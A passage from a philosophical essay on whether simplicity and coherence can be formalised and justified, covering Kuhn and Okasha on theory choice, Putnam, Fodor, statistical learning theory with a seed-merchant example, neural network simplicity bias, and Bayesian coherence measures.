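Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's method explains why people should prefer simple hypotheses. The proof that the predictions converge requires every computable pattern to have a weight above zero, but it does not require shorter programs to have more weight. Since there are infinitely many programs and the weights have a finite total, the weights must shrink as one goes down the list, but the list could be in almost any order. The method shows that it is good to consider many hypotheses, but not that the short ones should start with more weight.

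### Kuhn's five criteria

A scientist with a perfect measure of simplicity would still have to decide how much simplicity should count, as Kuhn pointed out in a 1977 essay. He held that scientists share five criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought these criteria guide scientists' choices without determining them, for two reasons that Okasha sets out in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011).

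Criteria such as simplicity are ambiguous. Kuhn thought Copernicus's astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's in one sense, because its mathematics was more economical, but not in another, because predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation in either system. Okasha thinks scientists can deal with this ambiguity by splitting a criterion into two, such as mathematical economy and ease of calculation. But they then have to decide how much weight to give each.

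The other reason is that the criteria conflict, and scientists weigh them differently. Suppose theory A scores 9 for simplicity and 5 for accuracy, and theory B scores 6 and 7. A scientist who gives the criteria equal weight will choose A, by 14 points to 13. One who counts accuracy twice will choose B, by 20 to 19. Kuhn thought both could be rational. He allowed that each might be following an algorithm, but he claimed that there are many acceptable algorithms and no neutral way to choose between them.

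A naturalist could suggest choosing the weights that have led to the best predictions. That would be a neutral test if everyone agreed on which predictions mattered most and which past cases to count. But if Norton is right that simplicity stands in for local facts, the weights that work best in astronomy may work badly in biology, and choosing which cases to count raises the reference class problem again.

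### Okasha's argument from voting

Okasha considers a more worrying possibility, that there is no acceptable algorithm for choosing theories. He treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the available theories. The algorithm is then like an electoral system, and Arrow's impossibility theorem about elections may apply to it.

Three theories and three criteria are enough to show the difficulty:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
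|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | A | B | C |
| Accuracy | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Suppose scientists judge theories on simplicity, accuracy and scope, and prefer one theory to another if it does better on at least two of the three. A beats B on simplicity and scope. B beats C on simplicity and accuracy. But C beats A on accuracy and scope, so the scientists' preferences form a cycle and no theory is best.

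The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Put in terms of theories, he set four conditions:

- The method gives a ranking whatever the criteria say.
- If every criterion favours one theory over another, so does the method.
- The method's ranking of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always gets its way.

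Arrow showed that no method can satisfy all four conditions when there are at least three options, though each condition sounds reasonable. If the theorem carries over to science, a method that satisfies the first three must follow a single criterion whenever that criterion ranks one theory above another. One such method is to choose the most accurate theory and use simplicity only to break ties. This would be a bad way to fit curves because it would lead to overfitting.

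Okasha finds a possible solution in the work of the economist Amartya Sen. Arrow's theorem assumes that the method receives only rankings. If scientists also know *how much* simpler or more accurate a theory is, and can compare amounts of simplicity with amounts of accuracy, they can add the scores. Statisticians do something like this when they score a curve on how well it fits and subtract a penalty for each parameter. Okasha's solution works to the extent that such comparisons are meaningful, and somebody still has to justify the size of the penalty.

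*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes another way to avoid the theorem, which is to use the same set of verdicts for every criterion. For example, scientists could rate each theory "good", "fair" or "poor" on each criterion. This requires less precise measurement than adding up scores, but someone still has to decide whether a "good" for simplicity counts as much as a "good" for accuracy, which is Kuhn's problem of weights in another form.

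A different reply rejects the first of the four conditions. An electoral system has to handle any set of rankings because voters can change their minds about candidates. But a theory's simplicity depends on what the theory claims, so Copernicus's theory cannot become less economical than Ptolemy's unless astronomers change one of them. If the criteria can rank the actual theories in only a few ways, the combinations that cause trouble may never arise. This reply seems right about many historical disputes. It doesn't refute Kuhn, though, because even if it removes the threat that no algorithm is acceptable, his original claim that too many are acceptable still stands.

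### An algorithm in the brain

Scientists use their brains to choose between theories. If a brain works like a computer, some algorithm already produces their judgments of simplicity and reasonableness, even though nobody has written it down. The failures of Carnap and Solomonoff would then mean only that the formula is hard to find.

The diagonal argument doesn't refute this reply. If people's brains follow an algorithm, there is some computable pattern that people will never detect, which is easy to believe. Putnam assumed in 1963 that people's inductive methods would eventually detect every computable pattern, but gave little reason to think so.

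Putnam answers in a note that the reply presupposes a successful computational account of scientific rationality, which he rejects. He refers readers to several of his works, including a 1985 paper called "Reflexive Reflections". That paper adapts the method that the logician Kurt Gödel used to show that any consistent formal system of arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Roughly, suppose that a program lists every statement that a certain person would be justified in accepting. It is possible to construct a statement, S, that amounts to "The program never lists S". If she were justified in believing that the program described her standards correctly, she could reason as follows:

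- If the program listed S, then S would be false, and the program would be telling her to accept a statement that she could see was false.
- Good standards would not do that, so the program does not list S.
- That is exactly what S claims, so she is justified in accepting S.
- A correct description of her standards would therefore list S, which contradicts the second step.

So she cannot be justified in believing that the program is a complete and correct description of how she ought to reason. The argument allows that her brain runs such a program, provided she can never verify it. It assumes that her standards are consistent enough for the second step to work. It concerns a program for *everything* she ought to accept, so it does not obviously apply to a more modest formula that only compares two theories for simplicity.

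A simpler objection to looking for the standard in the brain is that a full description of a scientist's brain would predict his mistakes as well as his successes. Newton, for example, spent years on fruitless work in alchemy and also developed the theory of gravity. Anyone extracting a standard of good reasoning from the description would have to decide which outputs were mistakes, and could not learn that from the description itself.

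Putnam's other answer is to doubt that such an algorithm would divide into reliabilist "methods". Suppose neuroscientists found that one large program produces all of a physicist's judgments. A reliabilist could treat the whole program as a single process, but its reliability score would combine her best work in physics with her guesses about the weather. Or he could divide the program into its working parts, but these might do things like retrieve memories or compare two quantities, and perhaps none would correspond to "seek the simplest theory compatible with what we know". Lyons hoped that psychologists would find divisions that suit reliabilism. Putnam doesn't prove that they won't, so his doubt is reasonable but not a refutation.

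### Fodor and the whole body of belief

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor believed that much of the mind works like a computer, but he thought judgments of simplicity were an exception. On the classical view of computation, each step responds only to the form of the symbols it operates on, just as a calculator adds numbers the same way whatever they count. Fodor argued that the simplicity of a hypothesis depends on how it fits with everything else the person believes, not on its form.

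The sentence "There is another planet" simplified astronomy when it was about Neptune, but the same sentence about Vulcan would complicate astronomy today, because general relativity has made Vulcan unnecessary. A computer could not detect this difference from the sentence alone. It would have to consult the background beliefs, and Fodor thought that any of them might matter.

A person judging a hypothesis cannot feasibly consult every combination of their beliefs. Just 50 beliefs form 2⁵⁰ possible sets, more than a thousand trillion, and a computer checking a million sets per second would need over 35 years to go through them. People have far more than 50 beliefs and sometimes judge a hypothesis in seconds.

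The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that Fodor had taken science as his model of ordinary thinking. Scientific theories come from communities that work for decades or centuries, with instruments and libraries, and many of the theories turn out to be wrong. An individual's judgments are quicker and much less thorough. Other defenders of the computational view add that a person can take distant beliefs into account without searching through all of their beliefs. A chemist whose reaction has slowed down thinks of the temperature and of impurities because her memory connects them with reaction rates. She might miss a relevant fact about the building's plumbing, but real chemists also miss facts like this.

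These replies weaken Fodor's claim that no computer could do what people do, but they are less helpful to someone who wants a formula for simplicity itself. If people consult only the beliefs that come to mind, their judgments approximate a standard that depends on all the evidence, and it is still unclear how to state that standard. People also need a way to bring the relevant beliefs to mind. A trick of memory may do this well enough, but a formula would have to specify it.

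### What trained networks contribute

Pinker also thought that neural networks could help to answer Fodor. A neural network is a computer system made of many simple connected units. Its designers choose the layout and the training procedure, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called parameters, to improve the outputs. A single output can depend on all the connections. A language model, for example, is a network trained to continue text. A word near the beginning of a long document can change how the model continues the last sentence, without a programmer having to write a rule about which earlier words are relevant.

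Networks can also be biased toward simple patterns without an explicit rule for simplicity. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 experiment by Chris Mingard and colleagues on networks that compute Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer to any combination of yes-or-no inputs. The researchers set the parameters at random, before any training, and recorded which function the network computed. They measured each function's complexity with a standard compression technique. Simple functions appeared far more often than complicated ones. A function's probability was roughly 2 raised to the power of minus its complexity, so a function that takes 10 more binary digits to describe is about 1,000 times rarer. The result did not depend much on how the researchers drew the random parameters.

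Mingard and colleagues suggest that this preference helps to explain why trained networks do well on new data, since patterns in real data also tend to be simple. They see a resemblance between the networks and Solomonoff's predictor. Sterkenburg finds the experiment interesting but doubts the comparison. Any computable method of prediction favours some patterns over others, and one can make whatever it favours count as "simple" by choosing a suitable description language. He thinks it is more useful to ask which kinds of data suit a network's preferences. Norton asks much the same question about scientists' preferences.

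These results show that a machine can favour simple patterns although nobody has stated a rule for simplicity. In one sense a trained network is a rule, since a computer can apply it without further judgment. The diagonal argument therefore applies to it, and any network that learns by a fixed procedure will fail to predict some computable sequence. But the rule is a very long list of numbers, and a scientist could not learn from reading it why one theory is simpler than another. If two networks with different layouts or training data ranked two theories differently, she could not tell from the numbers which network to trust. She would have to compare their track records on cases like hers, or judge for herself.

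## What learning theory proves about simplicity and error

A scientist who compares two networks by their track records assumes that success on past cases predicts success on new ones. *Statistical learning theory*, a branch of mathematics that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded around 1970, gives conditions under which that assumption is safe. One condition is a kind of simplicity, so the theory provides the strongest formal case that simplicity makes a method more reliable.

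### Sample error and true error

Suppose a seed merchant wants to predict which seeds in her store will germinate. A *hypothesis* is a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every seed, such as "It will germinate if it weighs more than 30 milligrams." Her *hypothesis class* is the set of rules she is willing to consider. She takes 1,000 seeds at random, then weighs and plants them. A rule's *sample error* is the proportion of these seeds that it gets wrong. Its *true error* is the probability that it will be wrong about another seed taken at random from the store. A rule with a true error of 0.1 therefore has a reliability of 0.9.

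The merchant can calculate a rule's sample error but not its true error. She could choose the rule with the lowest sample error, but if she considers enough rules, one of them may do well on these 1,000 seeds by luck and badly on the rest.

When the class is finite, the theory limits how much luck can matter. With probability at least 1 − *d*, the sample error and true error of every hypothesis in the class H differ by at most

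√[(ln|H| + ln(2/*d*)) / 2*n*]

Here |H| is the number of hypotheses, *n* is the number of seeds in the sample, ln is the natural logarithm, and *d* is the risk of an unrepresentative sample that the merchant will accept. If *d* is 0.05 and she considers a thousand rules, the bound is √[(6.91 + 3.69)/2,000], or about 0.073. If she considers a billion rules, it is √[(20.72 + 3.69)/2,000], or about 0.110. Considering a million times as many rules makes the bound only about 50% larger, because it depends on the logarithm of their number.

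The derivation in *Learning via Uniform Convergence*, a set of lecture slides from UMass Boston, has two steps. First, for a single rule chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two errors differ by more than ε to 2e^(−2*n*ε²). With *n* = 1,000 seeds and ε = 0.073, that limit is about 0.00005. Second, the chance that at least one of a thousand rules has such a large difference is at most the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most about 0.05.

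If the best-fitting of the thousand rules has a sample error of 0.10, the merchant can expect its true error to be at most about 0.173. She can also expect no other rule in the class to have a true error more than 0.146 lower. That margin is twice the bound of 0.073, because the sample may understate the chosen rule's error and overstate another's. But the whole class may be poor. If germination depends mainly on the age of the seeds, every rule about weight may be wrong 40% of the time.

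The bound holds regardless of what makes seeds germinate, as long as the sample and the new seeds are drawn at random from the same source. If the merchant uses her rule on seeds from another farm, the guarantee no longer applies. The theory assumes that someone has already chosen the right class of cases, so it doesn't solve Putnam's problem of reference classes.

### The VC dimension

Many useful hypothesis classes are infinite. The merchant's weight threshold could be any number, so ln|H| is infinite and the bound above is useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by measuring how many different patterns of answers the hypotheses in a class can fit. The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set of cases for which its hypotheses can fit every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

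Weight thresholds have a VC dimension of 1. Whether a single seed germinates or not, some threshold fits the result. With two seeds of different weights, no threshold fits the pattern in which the light one germinates and the heavy one doesn't. If the merchant instead plots weight against moisture and separates the seeds with a straight line, the VC dimension is 3. For any four seeds, there is a pattern that no straight line fits. For example, if four seeds form a square on the plot, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

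In these examples the class with more adjustable parameters has the higher VC dimension, but this isn't always so. Consider the curves *y* = sin(α*x*), which have one parameter, α. Let the answer be "yes" where the curve is above zero and "no" where it is below. Four values of α are enough to produce every pattern of answers at *x* = 0.1 and *x* = 0.01:

| Value of α | Answer at 0.1 | Answer at 0.01 |
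|---|---|---|
| π | Yes | Yes |
| 11π | No | Yes |
| 101π | Yes | No |
| 111π | No | No |

Adding 10π to α reverses the answer at 0.1 and leaves the answer at 0.01 unchanged, while adding 100π reverses only the answer at 0.01. Adding 1,000π does the same for a point at 0.001, and so on without end. The class can therefore match every pattern of answers on sets of any size, so its VC dimension is infinite. Someone who counts parameters will call this class very simple, but a good fit from it is worthless as evidence, because some curve in the class would have fitted any result.

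The theory's central theorem is that the best-fitting method has such a guarantee for every possible source of data if and only if the VC dimension is finite. If the VC dimension is V, sample and true error can differ by at most a constant times √[(V + ln(1/*d*))/*n*], so a lower V gives a stronger guarantee from the same amount of data.

VC dimension also avoids one difficulty with Kolmogorov complexity, which can change with the programming language. VC dimension depends only on which patterns the hypotheses fit, not on how they are worded, so people who grow up with the word "grue" will find the same VC dimension as everyone else for the same set of hypotheses. It can change if people divide up the data differently, for instance by treating each pair of emeralds as a single observation, but that also changes the number of observations, and so the learning problem.

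### Sterkenburg's argument for simple classes

Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, uses the theorem to argue for simplicity as a means to an end. Someone with a prediction problem and some prior knowledge wants a method that will probably find nearly the best hypothesis among those she considers. The theorem implies that she can have this guarantee only if she expresses her knowledge as a class of hypotheses with a finite VC dimension, and that the guarantee is stronger the lower the dimension. So she has a reason to make the class as simple as her knowledge allows. This argument supports Clendinnen's view of simplicity as a means to successful prediction, and it doesn't rely on the assumption that the truth is simple.

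But this argument supports simple *classes*, which need not contain simple hypotheses. The computer scientist Judea Pearl noticed in 1978 that similar results would hold for any equally small set of hypotheses, however complicated each one was. If the merchant wrote down a thousand bizarre rules about the seventh decimal place of a seed's weight, the bound would still be 0.073. If physicists consider only Einstein's and Whitehead's theories of gravity, the class has two members, and the mathematics provides no reason to prefer either.

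Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, agree that results like these don't show that simple hypotheses are more credible, but they think there is a practical reason to start with them. Someone who knows almost nothing about the answer needs a small class of hypotheses that still contains it. There are only about a thousand descriptions of up to nine binary digits, so she can start with those and raise the limit until she finds a hypothesis that fits. She could order the hypotheses differently, but length has a natural minimum, and there are relatively few short descriptions.

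On Sterkenburg's argument alone, the merchant should choose a class containing a single hypothesis, which has a VC dimension of 0. Her sample would then give her a very good estimate of that hypothesis's error, but she could learn nothing else from it. Her prior knowledge stops her from choosing such a class. If she has reason to think that both weight and moisture matter, she should not use a class that ignores moisture, even though it is simpler.

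### Trading fit against simplicity

People often know too little to settle on one simple class. In a sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2026) therefore defends *structural risk minimisation*. The merchant lists a series of classes before she sees the data, perhaps starting with straight boundaries and moving to increasingly flexible curves. She then chooses the hypothesis with the lowest sum of sample error and a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of its class. She picks a complicated curve over a straight line only if its better fit to the seeds outweighs its larger penalty.

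Suppose there are 100 classes, each containing the one before it, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. The merchant has 10,000 seeds and sets *d* at 0.05. If she just picks the best-fitting hypothesis from the largest class, the bound is proportional to √[(100 + 3.0)/10,000], or 0.101. If she uses the penalties, she has to add ln 100, or 4.6, because she is relying on 100 bounds at once. The result then depends on where the best hypothesis is:

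- If it is in the 25th class, the figure is √[(25 + 4.6 + 3.0)/10,000], or 0.057.
- If it is only in the 100th class, the figure is √[(100 + 4.6 + 3.0)/10,000], or 0.104.

The guarantee improves by over 40% if she is lucky and gets about 2% worse if she is not. It improves whenever the best hypothesis is in one of the first 95 classes. She will probably notice if she is unlucky. If the method chooses a badly fitting hypothesis from an early class, the tight bound for that class gives her good reason to think that the hypothesis really is bad and to start again with different classes.

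Sterkenburg presents this as a reply to Norton, who holds that only facts about the subject can justify preferring simpler curves. On Sterkenburg's view, the preference is a strategy, which can be sensible even if the truth turns out to be complicated. This seems right about the penalties, since the merchant loses little by using them. But how much she gains depends on whether she put good hypotheses early in the list, and Norton can say that only facts about seeds make one list better than another. Sterkenburg accepts that the theory doesn't determine which list to use.

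The merchant must also choose her list before she sees the data. Otherwise she could find an irregular curve that fits every seed perfectly, put it in a class of its own with a VC dimension of 0, and choose it with almost no penalty. Scientists often can't meet this condition, because they think of many of their theories while trying to explain data they already have.

### Harman and Kulkarni's use of the theory

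The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni brought these results into epistemology in their 2007 book *Reliable Reasoning*. They treated the problem of induction as a question about how reliable people's methods of inference are. This is close to Goldman's approach, but a reliabilist who uses learning theory can prove that a method is reliable instead of counting its past successes.

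They were reluctant to call low VC dimension "simplicity". Sterkenburg reports that they described structural risk minimisation as trading fit against "something else", because sine curves seem simple but have infinite VC dimension. They compared VC dimension with Popper's idea of falsifiability instead. A class that can fit any pattern of answers can never conflict with the data, so a class with low VC dimension is easier to falsify. Sterkenburg replies that ruling out more possibilities is one reasonable meaning of "simple", with the advantage of a proven connection to error.

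The guarantee suits process reliabilism in one respect, because it applies to a method before anyone has collected the data, and Goldman likewise judged a belief by the process that produced it. The guarantee does not strictly give the probability that the particular rule the merchant ends up with is good.

The theory also requires an exact description of that process, including the hypothesis class. The generality problem still arises when people apply the theory to actual reasoning, because the same rule can belong to different classes. The rule about seeds can belong to a class of a thousand rules, with a bound of 0.073, and to a class of a billion, with a bound of 0.110. The merchant can say which class she used because she wrote it down first, but nobody wrote down the class of theories from which Einstein chose general relativity, and there is no obvious fact about how large it was.

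### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* show why the mathematics doesn't determine which hypothesis class to use. Suppose the merchant has thirteen seeds and plants ten, all of which germinate. There are eight possible outcomes for the other three. If she predicts that all three will germinate, she will get three right in one outcome, two right in three outcomes, one right in three outcomes, and none right in one outcome, for an average of 1.5. Her average is the same if she predicts that none will germinate. In general, if every possible pattern counts equally, every method of prediction does as well on unseen cases as guessing.

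David Wolpert, who proved some of the early No Free Lunch theorems, applies them to track records in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). He imagines two scientists with the same set of favourite learning methods. Each tests the methods by hiding part of the data and seeing how well they predict it. One then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the method that did worst. The theorems imply that, without some assumption about the world, there is no reason to expect the first scientist to do better. Laudan's starting rule, which relies on past success, is therefore a substantial assumption.

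Counting every pattern equally is also a substantial assumption. It implies that the seeds that have germinated are no evidence about whether unplanted ones will, and hardly anyone believes that. But other versions of the theorem don't use averages. They show that for any method there is some possible situation in which it fails and another method succeeds. Putnam's diagonal argument showed something similar.

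Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain how learning theory can offer guarantees in spite of this. The theorems apply to methods that take only data as input. "Choose the best-fitting hypothesis" also needs a hypothesis class, and its guarantee is relative to the class the user supplies. Given a class of rules about weight, the method will find nearly the best one, but it can't establish that weight matters, which the merchant has to know already from botany or her experience with seeds.

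One can then ask what justifies her prior knowledge, and applying learning theory again to answer that would require another class. Sterkenburg thinks people should stop looking for a final answer and ask how best to improve the beliefs they have, much as Quine's sailors repair their ship at sea. He admits that engineers who build neural networks seldom start from carefully stated knowledge. They try different designs and keep those that work.

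### The three claims

These results give some support to each of the three claims in the opening section. They support formalisation because VC dimension is an exact measure of one kind of simplicity, and structural risk minimisation is an exact rule for weighing it against fit. People still need judgment to choose the classes. The results also partly answer Kuhn's question of how to weigh the criteria, because the bound determines the size of the penalty, rather than a scientist's taste.

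The claim about reliability has the most support. Simpler classes have provably better guarantees, whether or not the world is simple. However, the guarantee concerns predictions about cases drawn at random from a stable source, so it applies much better to seeds than to theories of gravity. The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects that people act on their beliefs, and their actions can change the source of the data. For example, a merchant who throws out all her light seeds is no longer making predictions about the store she sampled. Kelly also wants a link between simplicity and truth that doesn't depend on random errors in the data. Sterkenburg accepts that his argument doesn't explain why astronomers preferred Copernicus to Ptolemy.

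Learning theory supports generality only in a weak sense. The same theorem and the same measure of simplicity apply to seeds, stars and medical records, but no single hypothesis class or ordering of hypotheses from simple to complex is best for all of them. A reliabilist can therefore say in general that keeping a hypothesis class simple helps if the class is good, but Putnam can point out that someone still has to judge whether it is good.

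### Very large neural networks

The largest neural networks often predict well without keeping the class simple or trading fit for simplicity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe a 2017 experiment that drew attention to this. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took a standard set of labelled images and replaced the labels with random ones, so there was nothing to learn. Networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but they failed on new images. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks did well on new images, and they did almost as well without the usual techniques for discouraging complexity.

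Because the networks fitted the random labels, training must be able to reach more than a small and simple part of the class. The classical bounds therefore give no useful information about these networks. This is especially clear when the data contain errors. If 10% of the labels in a data source are unpredictably wrong, a network that fits its training examples perfectly has a sample error of 0 but a true error of at least 0.1, and more data cannot reduce the gap below 0.1.

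In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that as they made various models larger, the error on new data first fell and then rose, as the usual account of overfitting predicts. Surprisingly, once the models were more than large enough to fit the training data perfectly, the error fell again, sometimes to below its earlier minimum. None of this contradicts the theorems, because a method can succeed without a guarantee, but it does mean that a simple class doesn't explain the success.

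Many researchers attribute neural networks' success on new data to the preference for simple functions that Mingard and colleagues found in untrained networks. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Mingard and colleagues also weakened this preference by changing the networks' settings, and the networks then did worse on new data. This is better evidence than the preference alone because it suggests that the preference contributes to the success. The same paper argues that if the true pattern is simple, a fairly large share of all parameter settings will produce it, so even trying settings at random would find a good fit fairly soon.

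The preference helps only if the data suit it. Keinath-Esmail and Louis report that networks learn simple yes-or-no functions well but do badly on complex ones, which are the vast majority. Averaged over all such functions, the networks do no better than chance, as the no-free-lunch theorems require. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) makes the same point about real data, which are often highly structured. For example, pictures of a single handwritten digit may vary in only about 7 to 13 independent ways, although each picture has hundreds of pixels. On data closer to random, a preference for simplicity would probably do harm.

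Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these explanations use "simplicity" in a new sense. The classical theorems are about classes of functions, whereas networks are biased toward simple individual functions, and no theorem connects that kind of simplicity with low error. They think the familiar name makes a large assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to have proved that connection. A naturalist can reply that a measured effect is evidence even without a theorem, but the experiments on networks support a preference for simplicity only on data with the right structure. Keinath-Esmail and Louis conclude that the main open question is why the data people care about are so simple.

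## What probability theory proves about coherence and truth

Learning theory connects one kind of simplicity with a limit on error. Philosophers have looked for a similar theorem about coherence. If more coherent claims were always more likely to be true, other things being equal, a reliabilist could explain why coherence matters without treating it as a value in its own right. To look for such a theorem, philosophers needed a way to measure coherence.

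### Two measures

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis suggested in 1946 that a set of claims is coherent if each claim becomes more probable when one assumes the others. This definition does not say which of two sets is *more* coherent. In 1999 Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure that does. For two claims, A and B, it is

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The denominator is the probability that both claims would be true if they had nothing to do with each other. The measure is therefore 1 for unrelated claims and higher for claims that support each other. Erik Olsson and David Glass separately suggested measuring how much the claims *overlap*:

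P(A and B) / P(A or B)

This is 0 if the claims cannot both be true and 1 if they are equivalent.

The two measures can rank the same pairs in opposite orders. Suppose a nurse reports that a patient has two symptoms. In one case the symptoms are rare, and in the other they are common:

| Symptoms | Probability of each | Probability of both | Shogenji's measure | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.005 | 50 | 0.33 |
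| Common | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.82 |

A patient with one of the rare symptoms is 50 times as likely as the average patient to have the other, but the chance is still only 50%. A patient with one of the common symptoms has a 90% chance of having the other, which is only 1.8 times the average. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, says that overlap measures how well claims agree, while Shogenji's measure shows how striking their agreement is.

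### Choosing a measure by test cases

Philosophers often choose between measures by trying them on cases where the right answer seems obvious. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, describe two parties. Mr A will probably go to the first party (0.9), and Ms B, who avoids him, is less likely to go if he does (0.6) than if he doesn't (0.9). Mr A probably won't go to the second party (0.1). Here Ms B enjoys his company, and she is more likely to go if he does (0.5) than if he doesn't (0.1). For each party, one witness reports that Mr A went and another reports that Ms B went.

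Hartmann and Trpin think the reports about the second party clearly fit together better. Shogenji's measure gives the same ranking, with 3.6 for the second party and 0.95 for the first. Overlap gives the opposite ranking, with 0.26 for the second party and 0.55 for the first, because both people are likely to be at the first party whatever they think of each other. Branden Fitelson's measure, which averages how strongly the claims support one another and has a neutral point of 0, is positive for the second party and negative for the first.

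Another odd consequence of overlap is that adding a claim to a set can never raise it, because a longer list is never more likely to be entirely true or less likely to contain at least one truth. But "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety lives on the ground" seem to fit together better once someone adds that Tweety is a penguin.

Test cases are less helpful for larger sets of claims, where people's intuitions are weak. A general principle might work better. One such principle is that a set scores above the neutral point if all its claims support one another and below it if they all count against one another. Hartmann and Trpin generated 10,000 random probability distributions to see how often this principle applies. It applied to 2,400 of the sets with three claims, 227 of those with four, nine of those with five, and none of those with six. They conclude that we should judge a measure by how well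 it helps people pick out true information.

### A model of independent witnesses

Finding out whether coherence helps with this requires a model of where the claims come from. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann 2006) uses witnesses who are right more often than chance but not always. For example, a valley might have three villages with one observer in each, and all three observers report a flood.

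Let *a*₀ be the probability, before anyone hears the reports, that all three villages have flooded. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ be the probabilities that exactly one, two or three of them have not. The ratio *x* measures the observers' quality. It is the rate at which they report a flood when there isn't one, divided by the rate at which they report a flood when there is. If an observer reports 80% of real floods and reports a flood 8% of the time when there isn't one, *x* is 0.1. An *x* near 0 means the reports are almost always right, and an *x* of 1 means they are worthless.

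The model assumes that the observers are equally reliable and that their reports are independent, meaning that each observer responds only to what has happened in her own village.

If all three villages have flooded, the probability of getting three reports is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8. If one of them has not, it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.08, which is smaller by a factor of *x*. Every further false claim multiplies it by *x* again. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that all three reports are true is therefore

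*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³)

When *x* is 1, the denominator equals 1 and the formula gives *a*₀, so the reports make no difference. Michael Huemer proved a similar result in 1997 for two witnesses who report the same thing. His result contradicts the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who had argued that independent reports can support a claim by agreeing even if none has any credibility by itself.

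In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) accepts Huemer's theorem but thinks philosophers have read too much into it. He once dismissed a strange shadow in his house, and then his toddler's playful mention of a snake. When his six-year-old daughter also mentioned a snake a few days later, he connected the three events, searched the house and found a snake. Poston argues that each item became evidence only when he noticed that they cohered, which the theorem allows. But if he had thought it at all possible that the children were describing something real, the toddler's remark should already have made a snake slightly more probable. In that case *x* was a little below 1 from the start, and the ordinary model covers the story.

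### Two valleys

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three claims with different prior probabilities. We can treat them as reports of floods in two valleys, North and South:

| Prior probability that | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| all three villages have flooded | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| exactly one has not | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| exactly two have not | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| none has flooded | 0.55 | 0.05 |

With good observers, for whom *x* is 0.1, the probability that all three reports are true is higher in South:

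- North: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.001 + 0.00055) = 0.61
- South: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.007 + 0.00005) = 0.65

With poor observers, for whom *x* is 0.9, it is higher in North, by 0.062 to 0.060. The order changes when *x* is 0.2.

Good observers seldom make even one mistake, so the main risk is that exactly one report is false, and this was more likely in North. Poor observers could easily make two or three mistakes. South's reports are most likely to go wrong through two mistakes and North's through three, and three mistakes are less likely than two.

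A measure of coherence is supposed to depend on the claims and not on who reports them, so it must rank the two valleys the same way whatever *x* is. If it ranks North as more coherent, the more coherent reports are less likely to be true when the observers are good. If it ranks South as more coherent, the more coherent reports are less likely to be true when the observers are poor. Initial plausibility cannot explain the difference, because *a*₀ is the same for both sets of claims.

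Both measures above fail in this way. If the three villages in each valley are equally likely to flood, Shogenji's measure is 2.2 for North and 0.69 for South, and the overlap is 0.11 for North and 0.05 for South. Both measures therefore rank North above South, which is wrong whenever *x* is below 0.2.

The problem does not arise when there are only two claims and *a*₀ is fixed. The remaining probability is then divided between the case where one claim is false and the case where both are. Moving some of it from the first case to the second makes the claims more coherent on all the measures Bovens and Hartmann knew of. It also always makes the reports more likely to be true, because *x*² is smaller than *x*.

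### Ties and incomparable sets

Bovens and Hartmann modelled their argument on Arrow's theorem about voting, and like Arrow they ask which of their assumptions to give up. They think the weakest assumption is that one can always say which of two sets is more coherent. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003) they therefore construct a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of sets and leaves others unranked. North and South would be one of the unranked pairs. They have also suggested describing coherence with several numbers instead of one.

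Olsson points out a gap in their argument. A measure that gives North and South the same degree of coherence never ranks the wrong valley higher, so perhaps philosophers could keep a complete ranking by treating all such pairs as ties.

A measure that used ties to avoid every mistake would give the same score to all sets of three claims that have the same *a*₀ and no zero probabilities. Suppose a third valley, East, has prior probabilities of 0.05, 0.28, 0.10 and 0.57. When *x* is 0.1, the probability that all its reports are true is 0.63, which is higher than North's figure and lower than South's. When *x* is 0.9, it is 0.063, slightly higher than both. South's reports are therefore more likely to be true than East's with good observers and less likely with poor ones, so the two sets have to tie, as North and South do. East and North must then tie as well, although East's reports are more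 likely to be true than North's for every *x* between 0 and 1. Similar chains of ties connect all the sets that meet these conditions.

Putnam could cite the result against anyone who hopes to replace judgments of coherence with a single number. But it doesn't show that calculation can't replace these judgments. Someone who knows *x* and the prior probabilities can work out exactly how likely the reports are to be true without measuring coherence. This is difficult for a naturalist to rely on, because scientists seldom know these numbers. An observer can look up how often a village has flooded, but there is no record of how often theories of gravity have been true. Somebody has to judge the prior probabilities of such theories, and Putnam would say that this is a judgment of reasonableness.

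### Olsson's result

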